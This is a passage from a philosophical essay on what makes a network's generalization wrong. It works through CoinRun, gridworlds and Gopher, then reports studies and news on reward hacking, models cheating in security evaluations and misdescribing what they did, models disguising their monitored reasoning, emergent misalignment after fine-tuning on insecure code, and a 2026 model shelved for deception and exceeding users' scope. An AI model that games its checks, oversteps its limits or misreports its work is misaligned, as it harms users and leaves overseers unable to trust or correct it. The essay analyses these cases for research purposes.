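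The proposal does not determine f* on its own. Any standard a team adopts has a particular content, so the sceptic can ask which standard the team adopted. People can also adopt conflicting standards, as a system's owner and an attacker do, and Boghossian's structure gives no reason to prefer the owner's.

### Primitive normativity

Ginsborg's account of meaning uses a more basic kind of "ought", which she calls primitive. On her view, roughly, a speaker means something by a word if she is disposed both to use it in a certain way and to take those uses to be appropriate. The speaker doesn't need a rule that makes them appropriate, or to know beforehand what the word means. Her disposition to use the word determines what it means, and her attitude distinguishes her from a parrot, which makes the same sounds without meaning anything. If she slips and says something she is disposed to regard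 as inappropriate, she has made a mistake.

The account describes some of the developers' reactions well. Someone who watches the agent run past a moved coin can see at once that it has gone wrong, without relying on a definition of the game that the sceptic could reinterpret. The maze is a less promising case for the account, because observers may react to it differently.

The account is less helpful when applied to the networks themselves. The maze agent has no attitude towards its moves. It assigns a probability to each action, but these probabilities describe what it is likely to do, not what it considers appropriate. A language model, by contrast, can give an opinion of its own conduct when asked. If we treated those opinions as primitive attitudes, a model that cheated on a task would have made a mistake by its own standard if it then condemned the cheating, but not if it approved.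 Its users would have the same complaint in both cases.

This illustrates an objection by the philosopher Olivia Sultanescu, who argues that Kripke's sceptic sets two requirements. Whether a use is correct must not depend on the speaker's perspective on it, but the speaker must have a perspective on it, or her behaviour would be arbitrary. Ginsborg's account meets the second requirement but not the first. Alexander Miller adds that it is hard to understand what it would be for a speaker to take a use as appropriate without already taking the word to have a meaning or a standard. Primitive normativity may be part of what makes a creature a speaker, but f* must not depend on what the network finds appropriate.

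### Thermostats and people who follow rules

Someone might still want to say that the agent ought to have gone to the coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes norms for action, which concern what people ought to do, from norms of being, which concern what ought to be the case. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20°C and the room is at 15°C, but the heating is off because a contact in the thermostat has corroded. The owner can say that the heating ought to be on. This is a norm of being, and it doesn't imply that the thermostat has a duty. The norms for action apply to people. The owner ought to replace the thermostat if she wants a warm room, and if she is a tenant, her landlord may have promised to replace it.

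The "ought" in CoinRun is like the one about the heating. Shah and colleagues do not require a system to represent a goal or want anything before they say it has misgeneralized its goal, so their definition covers systems that nobody would hold to a duty. Their capability condition supports the same reading. If "ought" implies "can", somebody has to be able to make the agent get the coin. The agent is capable in their sense if only a little tuning would make it do the task well, and the developers would do that tuning.

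A failure can give people different obligations because they can do different things about it. The developer can retrain the agent. A warehouse operator that has bought the agent may be unable to retrain it, but can keep it away from mazes with yellow gems. A worker who notices the problem can report it. Their obligations also depend on what they know and whom the failure would harm, and none of this follows from the fact that the agent's output differs from f*.

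A person who follows a rule is in a different position. A nurse who gives medicine according to a dosage chart, for example, looks up the patient's weight, works out the dose, corrects herself if she notices that she has read the wrong line, and cites the chart if a doctor asks why she gave that amount. If she gives too much, we can say that she herself ought to have given less.

Boghossian lists four conditions for following a rule. The person must have accepted the rule, and her acceptance must determine whether what she did was correct, explain why she did it, and justify her in doing it. The nurse can meet all four. A working thermostat meets something like the explanation condition, since its setting explains why the heating comes on, but the setting doesn't give the thermostat a reason to turn the heating on. So finding that a representation of a rule or goal causes a network's behaviour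 wouldn't by itself show that the network follows the rule as the nurse does.

Boghossian thinks that justification is the really hard problem, and that Kripke conflated it with the question of whether meaning is normative. When a woman sees a green thing and calls it "green", her grasp of the word seems to justify her choice in a way she is aware of, and it is hard to explain how. Perception can justify beliefs without being a normative concept, so a full account of correctness could still leave this justification unexplained. For a network, the same kind of problem arises only if we want to say that it had a reason for its output.

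It is unclear what it means even for a person to be guided by a rule. If she had to think of the rule and infer what it required each time, that inference would itself follow a rule, which she would need another inference to apply, and so on. Boghossian has used this regress to argue against making such a thought a requirement for rule-following. Some philosophers conclude that the most basic rule-following is "blind", with no prior thought about the rule. But then they have to explain how it differs from merely regular behavior, and W. V. Quine warned that "rule" might become a label that explains nothing. There is no agreed test for rule-following in people that researchers could apply to networks.

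An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows that an agent can have access to a standard of correctness without being guided by it. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated world in an order it didn't know beforehand. In training, it learned to follow an expert bot that visited them correctly. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always used a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too and kept receiving negative rewards. Its input included its past rewards, so it had information about whether its moves were correct, but it did not change course.

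### Models that can state the rule

Language models are better candidates than these agents, because they can state what a rule requires and whether an act breaks it. The most relevant evidence comes from reward hacking, also called specification gaming. It bears on whether a rule that a model can state affects what the model does, though it isn't evidence of goal misgeneralization as such.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a report on reward hacking in June 2025. Models had exploited flaws in the scoring of their tasks, and when METR asked them about such conduct, they acknowledged that it was not what users wanted. METR also tried adding instructions to the prompt. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

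| Instruction added to the prompt | Reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

This is a good test because if a rule guides a model, adding the rule to the prompt should change what the model does. Telling the model not to cheat made no difference, and the model cheated more when asked to use the intended methods. These small differences probably mean little. The figures come in steps of 5%, as they would with 20 runs per prompt, in which case the gap between 70% and 80% is only two runs. But none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

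The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated computer systems and find a hidden string of characters. Each task has rules about which systems and methods are in scope. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, cheating means going out of scope or doing something the rules forbid in order to take a shortcut. A language model monitor read the complete record of each attempt and marked any cheating. AISI adjusted the monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that people had identified. Since the monitor can miss cases, the reported cheating rates are lower bounds.

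Every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems that were not targets. Nobody had prompted them to. In one evaluation, which AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own infrastructure.

When AISI asked the models afterwards about their actions, they did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time. Often they described the action but called it allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding. So models that cheat do not always acknowledge it as those in METR's report did. In many cases, the results also don't show whether a model knew that the rule forbade the act and did it anyway, or applied the rule differently from the people who wrote it. Rogero cites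 a benchmark in which the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes. The benchmark's author takes this to suggest that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

Some evidence does favour the first explanation. Rogero reports that models sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat while referring to those instructions in their reasoning. AISI found cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. In these cases the model had the rule available when it acted, so ignorance of the rule alone does not explain its failure.

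A model that states a rule correctly has shown that it can classify acts by the rule, but not that the rule helped to produce its own behaviour. Training could teach the model to state rules and to act in different ways, since it can learn to describe good conduct from books and human ratings, and learn how to act on programming tasks from automatic scores. One experiment fits this picture. According to Rogero, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research fine-tuned the model o3 with assumptions about what users, developers and the grading algorithm preferred, to see which it favoured when these conflicted. It strongly favoured the grader, and more so as training progressed.

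On the other hand, breaking a rule does not show that a system is never guided by it. A hockey player who deliberately spears an opponent with his stick breaks a rule he accepted by joining the game, but he may follow it for the rest of the season. A model that cheats in some runs could likewise be following the rule in others. AISI also describes models that considered cheating and then refrained. These cases look more like guidance than anything the maze agent does, although a model's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its action. A more informative test would be to remove the rule from the prompt, or reverse it, and see whether the same models still refrained.

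Training might also strengthen the connection. Some developers train models to recall a written specification and reason about it before they answer. If the specification then affects the model's answers across many new cases, that would be better evidence that it guides the model than the model's ability to recite it. But training on the reasoning can make this evidence less reliable. Rogero reports that when developers include a monitor of a model's reasoning in the training signal, the model can learn to disguise its reasoning and continue to reward hack.

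Inoculation prompting gives more indirect evidence that rules influence models. Anthropic had found that models which learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. Rogero calls this more successful than ordinary training on human feedback, which removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Nobody understands well why the method works, and it has known gaps, but the same hack seems to teach a model different things depending on whether the prompt allows it.

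If a future model did follow its specification as the nurse follows her chart, it would make sense to apply some norms for action to it, and to say that the model, and not only its makers, ought to have acted differently. Its makers would keep their own obligations, as a hospital does when it gives a careful nurse a chart with the wrong doses.

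## Cases on which the standards give different verdicts

Researchers can find out that a network is wrong only by comparing it with something else. CoinRun shows that the four candidate standards sometimes disagree about which outputs are correct, so researchers can't simply use whichever is easiest to apply. Several other published results and a commercial decision from 2026 show where such disagreements come from.

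### A misleading guide

The agent that Shah and colleagues paired with a misleading bot came from another team's research on how agents learn from one another. In training, the bot that showed the correct order of the coloured spheres sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent also learned to remember the order. The agent's rewards and penalties depended only on the spheres it visited, not on staying near the bot, although a separate loss trained it to predict the bot's position.

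In the test, the bot no longer dropped out. The researchers ran each kind of bot with 100 random seeds, in worlds with five spheres and various obstacles. When the agent followed the misleading bot, called the "anti-expert", it did far worse than a policy that moves at random.

This is clearly an error under the reward code, which applies to the new situation unchanged. An agent that stood still would have avoided the penalties. It is also an error under the designers' intention. Shah and colleagues wanted an agent that follows the bot until a penalty shows that the order is wrong, and then explores on its own. The team that built the agent also saw its habit of following bad guides as a problem, and suggested training it with a wider range of bots.

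The training population doesn't settle whether the agent went wrong. The bot was always right in training, so "follow the bot" and "follow the bot until it leads you to a penalty" earned the same reward in every training case. Under the standard of use, the verdict depends on the user. Someone who wants the spheres visited in order will say that the agent went wrong, but someone who wants a robot that stays with its guide, even a bad one, will be satisfied, and the training feedback is consistent with that purpose.

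### Shields without monsters

The training population is sometimes relevant to judging goal misgeneralization. In Monster Gridworld, another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 point when a monster catches it, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best policy is to concentrate on shields while any monsters remain and on apples after that.

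The researchers trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and tested them on episodes of 200. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does well in training. In the longer episodes, the agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields they no longer needed. They gathered more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had seen monster-free grids often enough to behave almost exactly like those trained on 200.

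The agents with short training had the relevant information. They had earned points for eating apples and had never earned a point for picking up a shield. "Almost always" also means that a few training steps had no monsters, and on those steps the best action was to go for an apple. The agents were therefore wrong by the standard of the training population. As with relocated coins in 2% of CoinRun levels, the mistake lost little reward in training because the situation was rare, and it lost much more when the situation became common.

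The reward code and the designers' intention give the same verdict. So does any use that fits the training feedback, because a user who wanted shields for their own sake would have to regard the lack of a reward for each shield as a mistake. The agents' fault was one of degree, though, since they did not ignore apples and their behaviour fell between the intended goal and a fixed preference for shields.

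### Felling the last tree

Shah and colleagues' Tree Gridworld has no separate test. An agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops down, and it goes on acting and learning indefinitely. The grid holds up to ten trees, and new ones appear more often when more are standing. With n trees left, the chance of a new one at each step is

chance = 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11)

or one in a million, if that is larger. This comes to about 0.29 with nine trees and 0.087 with one. With none, the agent has to wait a million steps on average.

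At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped down a tree. As it improved, its reward rose and the number of trees fell, until it had chopped down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the grid running in parallel. A long period of almost no reward followed. The agent then learned to leave the last few trees standing, and eventually it chopped often only when there were at least seven. In a variant where trees never grow back on a bare grid, the agent chopped them all down and could not recover.

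Shah and colleagues treat everything the agent has experienced up to a given step as its training data at that step. Just before the collapse, the agent had been so bad at chopping that getting better at it had always brought more reward. Its data fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible", so felling the last tree was not an error judged against those data. After the collapse, the data also included many bare grids and their poor rewards, which made the same act an error. A defender of the population standard could avoid this shift by taking the population to be every situation the game can produce. But the agent had not sampled from that population, and one would have to read the game's rules to know what it contained.

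As in Keys and Chests, the verdict of the reward depends on the discount γ. Suppose one tree is left. If the agent fells it, it gets 1 point and then almost nothing. If it spares the tree and fells each new one as it appears, its expected total, ignoring the time it spends walking, is

0.087 × γ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 this is about 8.6, and felling the last tree is a serious mistake. With γ = 0.9 it is about 0.78, and felling the last tree is correct. The two choices are equally good when γ is about 0.92. Shah and colleagues call sustainable chopping optimal, which is right when γ is above that value.

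"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals" also calls sustainable tree harvesting the intended goal, and a forester who wants a steady supply of wood would agree. But a farmer who wants to clear the land would be pleased with a grid that has no trees left. Until the tree population collapsed, all the feedback fitted the farmer's purpose as well as the forester's.

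### "What's 6?"

In another experiment, Shah and colleagues did no further training. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten short dialogues. In each one, a person asks a computer to evaluate an expression such as q + f, and the computer asks for the two unknown values one at a time and then gives the answer. The researchers treated these dialogues as the training data and tested the model on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns.

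When an expression had one or three unknowns, Gopher usually asked for the values it needed and then answered. When there were no unknowns, it tended to ask a pointless question first. For example, when the person asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", and after the person typed 6, it correctly answered 8.

The ten examples fit several rules, including "ask for every unknown", "ask exactly twice" and "ask at least once before answering". Gopher's behaviour with one and three unknowns shows that it wasn't following "ask exactly twice", and its behaviour with none fits "ask at least once". But the examples don't show which rule was right. All ten had two unknowns, so expressions with one or three were just as far outside their population as expressions with none. If that population were the standard, it would give no basis for calling Gopher right with one or three unknowns and wrong with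 none.

Gopher's response can be called wrong because the prompt included an instruction describing a computer that handles expressions with "zero or more" unknowns and "provides the value of the expression when the values of all variables are known". This explicitly covers 6 + 2, which has no unknowns. The people who wrote the prompt were both users of Gopher and designers of the small dialogue system they made from it, and in both roles they had asked for something else. Gopher's training loss can't be used to judge the response, because nobody had written a continuation of this text to compare it with.

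The dialogues also include simple mistakes. When Gopher was asked for 6 + u and told that u was −4, it answered −4 instead of 2. This error doesn't suggest that the model was following a different rule about when to ask questions.

### Advice for a shoplifter

The designers' intention was clear in most of these cases, but it is less clear for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suspected that nearly all of its training questions had been innocent, in which case "give an informative answer" would have fitted the feedback as well as "give an informative answer if the question is harmless". This is the one case where they left open whether the behavior was goal misgeneralization, because the people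 who rated the answers might have preferred the harmful one.

Those people were told to do something close to that. OpenAI employed about 40 contractors to write and rank responses (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). When the contractors were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The evaluation instructions made an exception for a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, if the stakes were low. But they also said that a harmless response should not promote illegal activity, so the exception would be unlikely to cover a guide to theft.

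A contractor could therefore rank the advice above a refusal when following the training instructions and below a refusal when following the evaluation instructions. OpenAI's aims need not have been contradictory. Ouyang and colleagues write that they allowed the model to produce harmful responses when users asked for them, and that doing otherwise would have required difficult design decisions. Whether a response does harm depends on where people use it, and a model that learns to refuse may start refusing innocent requests. OpenAI probably wanted a harmless model in the end and accepted a less harmless one for the time being.

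If so, the advice fell short of what OpenAI ultimately wanted, but the model had not misgeneralized its goal. Training had favoured answers of that kind, so the fault lay in the feedback. The two sets of instructions show the gap between the ideal and design objectives.

The actual feedback on such questions is uncertain. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed, in a private exchange with Shah and colleagues, that it was probably quite noisy, with some contractors preferring the harmful answers and others not. This is plausible because any two of the training contractors agreed on only about 73% of comparisons, and OpenAI had just one contractor label most comparisons to save money. Contractors marked 6.9% of the prompts in the reward model's training data as containing sensitive content, and only some of those would be requests for help with a crime.

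The population standard has the same problem, because the same contractors labeling the same responses would produce a different population of labels under each set of instructions. The downstream-use standard also gives no single verdict unless a particular user is specified. The advice suits a thief and might suit a consultant looking for weak points in a shop's security, but it doesn't suit the shopkeeper. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked contractors to mark outputs as potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs.

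### Insecure code and harmful answers

The feedback for InstructGPT is in doubt because records are missing. In a more recent experiment, the researchers chose every training example themselves, but there is still a dispute about whether the examples were correct.

In a study released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026), the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original. Asked for philosophical reflections, it said that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice in response to other questions. The researchers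 call this emergent misalignment. Nature Asia's English summary (2026) adds that the effect also appeared in a model from Alibaba, and that it remains unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to another.

In the study's control experiment, users in the training examples asked for the insecure code for teaching purposes, and fine-tuning on the same code did not produce the broadly harmful answers.

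Neither the people who wanted a coding assistant nor the people who asked the questions wanted these answers. Neither the fine-tuning loss nor the population of fine-tuning examples can be used to judge them, because the examples contain no answer to a question about humanity's future. If the population also included everything GPT-4o had learned from earlier, the harmful answers would count as errors, but the insecure code might too.

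The loss may even favour the model that gives worse answers. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), an anonymous blog post that gives a second-hand account of follow-up research, reports that a generally misaligned model reaches a lower loss than one that misbehaves only on the narrow task.

Whether emergent misalignment is goal misgeneralization depends on whether the training examples were correct, since the definition requires correct feedback. Suppose a man fine-tunes a model because he wants insecure code and nothing else. By his standard, every example was correct, and the model generalized wrongly when it extended what it had learned to other subjects and gave violent advice. A programmer who asks for working code and gets code with a hidden flaw would say that the examples were wrong from the start. On her view, the feedback was at fault because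 it rewarded the model for harming the people it was supposed to help, and the violent advice is another instance of that behavior.

The programmer has no such complaint about the teaching examples, because those users asked for flawed code and got it. So the two sets of examples contain the same code but differ in whether it was the right response to the request, and the models trained on them behaved differently. Perhaps the models responded to whether the code betrayed the user. That would fit the results, but nobody knows how the behaviour spreads, so other explanations are possible.

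Inoculation prompting uses the same effect deliberately. In one experiment, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained models on insecure code under a standing instruction that described the model as "a malicious, evil assistant". It found no emergent misalignment when it tested the models without this instruction, or with one that called for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

But the tendency had not disappeared. The instruction "You are evil" easily brought the harmful answers back. "You write insecure code" brought them back to some degree, and harmful answers also appeared with "You write secure code".

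Adding an instruction to a training example can change whether its output is correct, even though the output stays the same. Flawed code is a fitting response to a request for malice, so the inoculated examples are less open to criticism than the originals. Whether the model's harmful answers are wrong depends on the prompt. A user who types "You are evil" has arguably asked for them, though a developer who wants the model to resist malicious instructions would still count them as errors. A user who types "You write secure code" has not asked for them, and both the user and the developer would call them wrong. The fine-tuning loss and examples don't determine whether the answers are wrong in either case.

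### A model that OpenAI held back

Companies have to reach verdicts like these before they release a model. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* gives the reasons provided by OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain. The model had fallen short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system follows human intent. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and at times did not accurately disclose what it had and had not done. It also had trouble with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", pushing ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

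OpenAI's decision combined the designers' intention with downstream use. Users set limits on what the model may do in a particular task, and OpenAI decided that these limits matter and how reliably a model must respect them before release. None of the reports suggests that OpenAI consulted the model's training reward or asked which situations its training data had covered. A high score for finished work would not have changed the decision. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and worse at staying within users' limits.

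Even with both standards, the correct behaviour is not always obvious. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* quotes Jain on the need to find "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness". Suppose a user asks an agent to update a budget, but the file is locked. Giving up at once would be lazy, and hunting for a colleague's password would exceed the agent's authority. The agent could also edit a copy of the file, but whether this is acceptable may depend on things that neither OpenAI nor the user has thought about.

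Later releases suggest that OpenAI treats the requirement as a matter of degree. In October it released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI described this model as more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about obstacles. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) repeats OpenAI's explanation that the canceled version 6.1 had not been good enough at staying within its authorization or at telling users about its work.

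Yet the new model had a similar weakness. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's safety documentation as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The decline may have been smaller than in version 6.1, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to accept it. But wanting honest reports doesn't determine how many incomplete ones are too many, so OpenAI had to choose a threshold.

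It is also unclear whether GPT-6.1 Astra misgeneralized a goal. If its training rewarded finishing tasks even when the model overstepped its limits to do so, the feedback was incorrect and the behavior was specification gaming. If training consistently penalized overstepping and the model still did it in new situations, its overstepping was closer to goal misgeneralization. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause.

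### The verdicts compared

In the table, "no verdict" means the standard doesn't settle the case, and "unknown" means it might, but the necessary facts are not public.

| Behaviour | Designers' intention | Training loss or reward | Training population | Downstream use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the anti-expert | Wrong | Wrong | No verdict | Wrong for a user who wants the correct order |
| Collecting shields when no monsters are left | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
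| Felling the last tree | Wrong | Wrong if γ is above about 0.92 | No verdict before the collapse, wrong after it | Wrong for a forester, right for a farmer clearing land |
| Asking "What's 6?" | Wrong | No verdict | No verdict | Wrong |
| Advising a shoplifter | Acceptable in training, wrong in evaluation | Unknown | Depends on the labellers' instructions | Depends on the user |
| Harmful answers after training on insecure code | Wrong | No verdict | No verdict from the fine-tuning examples | Wrong |
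| Harmful answers from an inoculated model told "You write secure code" | Wrong | No verdict | No verdict from the fine-tuning examples | Wrong |
| Exceeding a user's limits (GPT-6.1 Astra) | Wrong | Unknown | Unknown | Wrong |

The surplus shields case is the only one in which the generalization is wrong by all four standards without qualification. Its training data included the situation in which the agents later failed, which is unusual for an example of goal misgeneralization.

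In the anti-expert and "What's 6?" cases, the people involved have already said what they wanted, so only standards tied to the training cases fail to settle which behaviour is correct. More observations of the same kind would not help those standards settle it. The designers could add bad guides to the training worlds, or expressions without unknowns to the prompt, but they would use what they already want to decide the right behaviour in the new cases. The same applies to the inoculated model that gives harmful answers when told that it writes secure code.

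The dispute about the last tree can be settled by arithmetic once somebody has decided how much future rewards count and whether the owner wants wood or empty land.

In the shoplifting case, OpenAI's records could show how contractors ranked answers to requests for help with crimes, and so whether the training feedback favoured the advice. OpenAI would still have to decide which of its two instructions expressed the standard for the model. In the emergent misalignment case, the harmful answers were clearly wrong. Whether they were a failure of generalization depends on whose purpose the insecure code was meant to serve, and measuring the model cannot determine that.

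OpenAI can determine which kind of fault GPT-6.1 Astra showed by checking whether training rewarded runs in which the model had overstepped its limits. It is up to OpenAI and its users to decide, preferably beforehand, how far an agent may go when it meets an obstacle.
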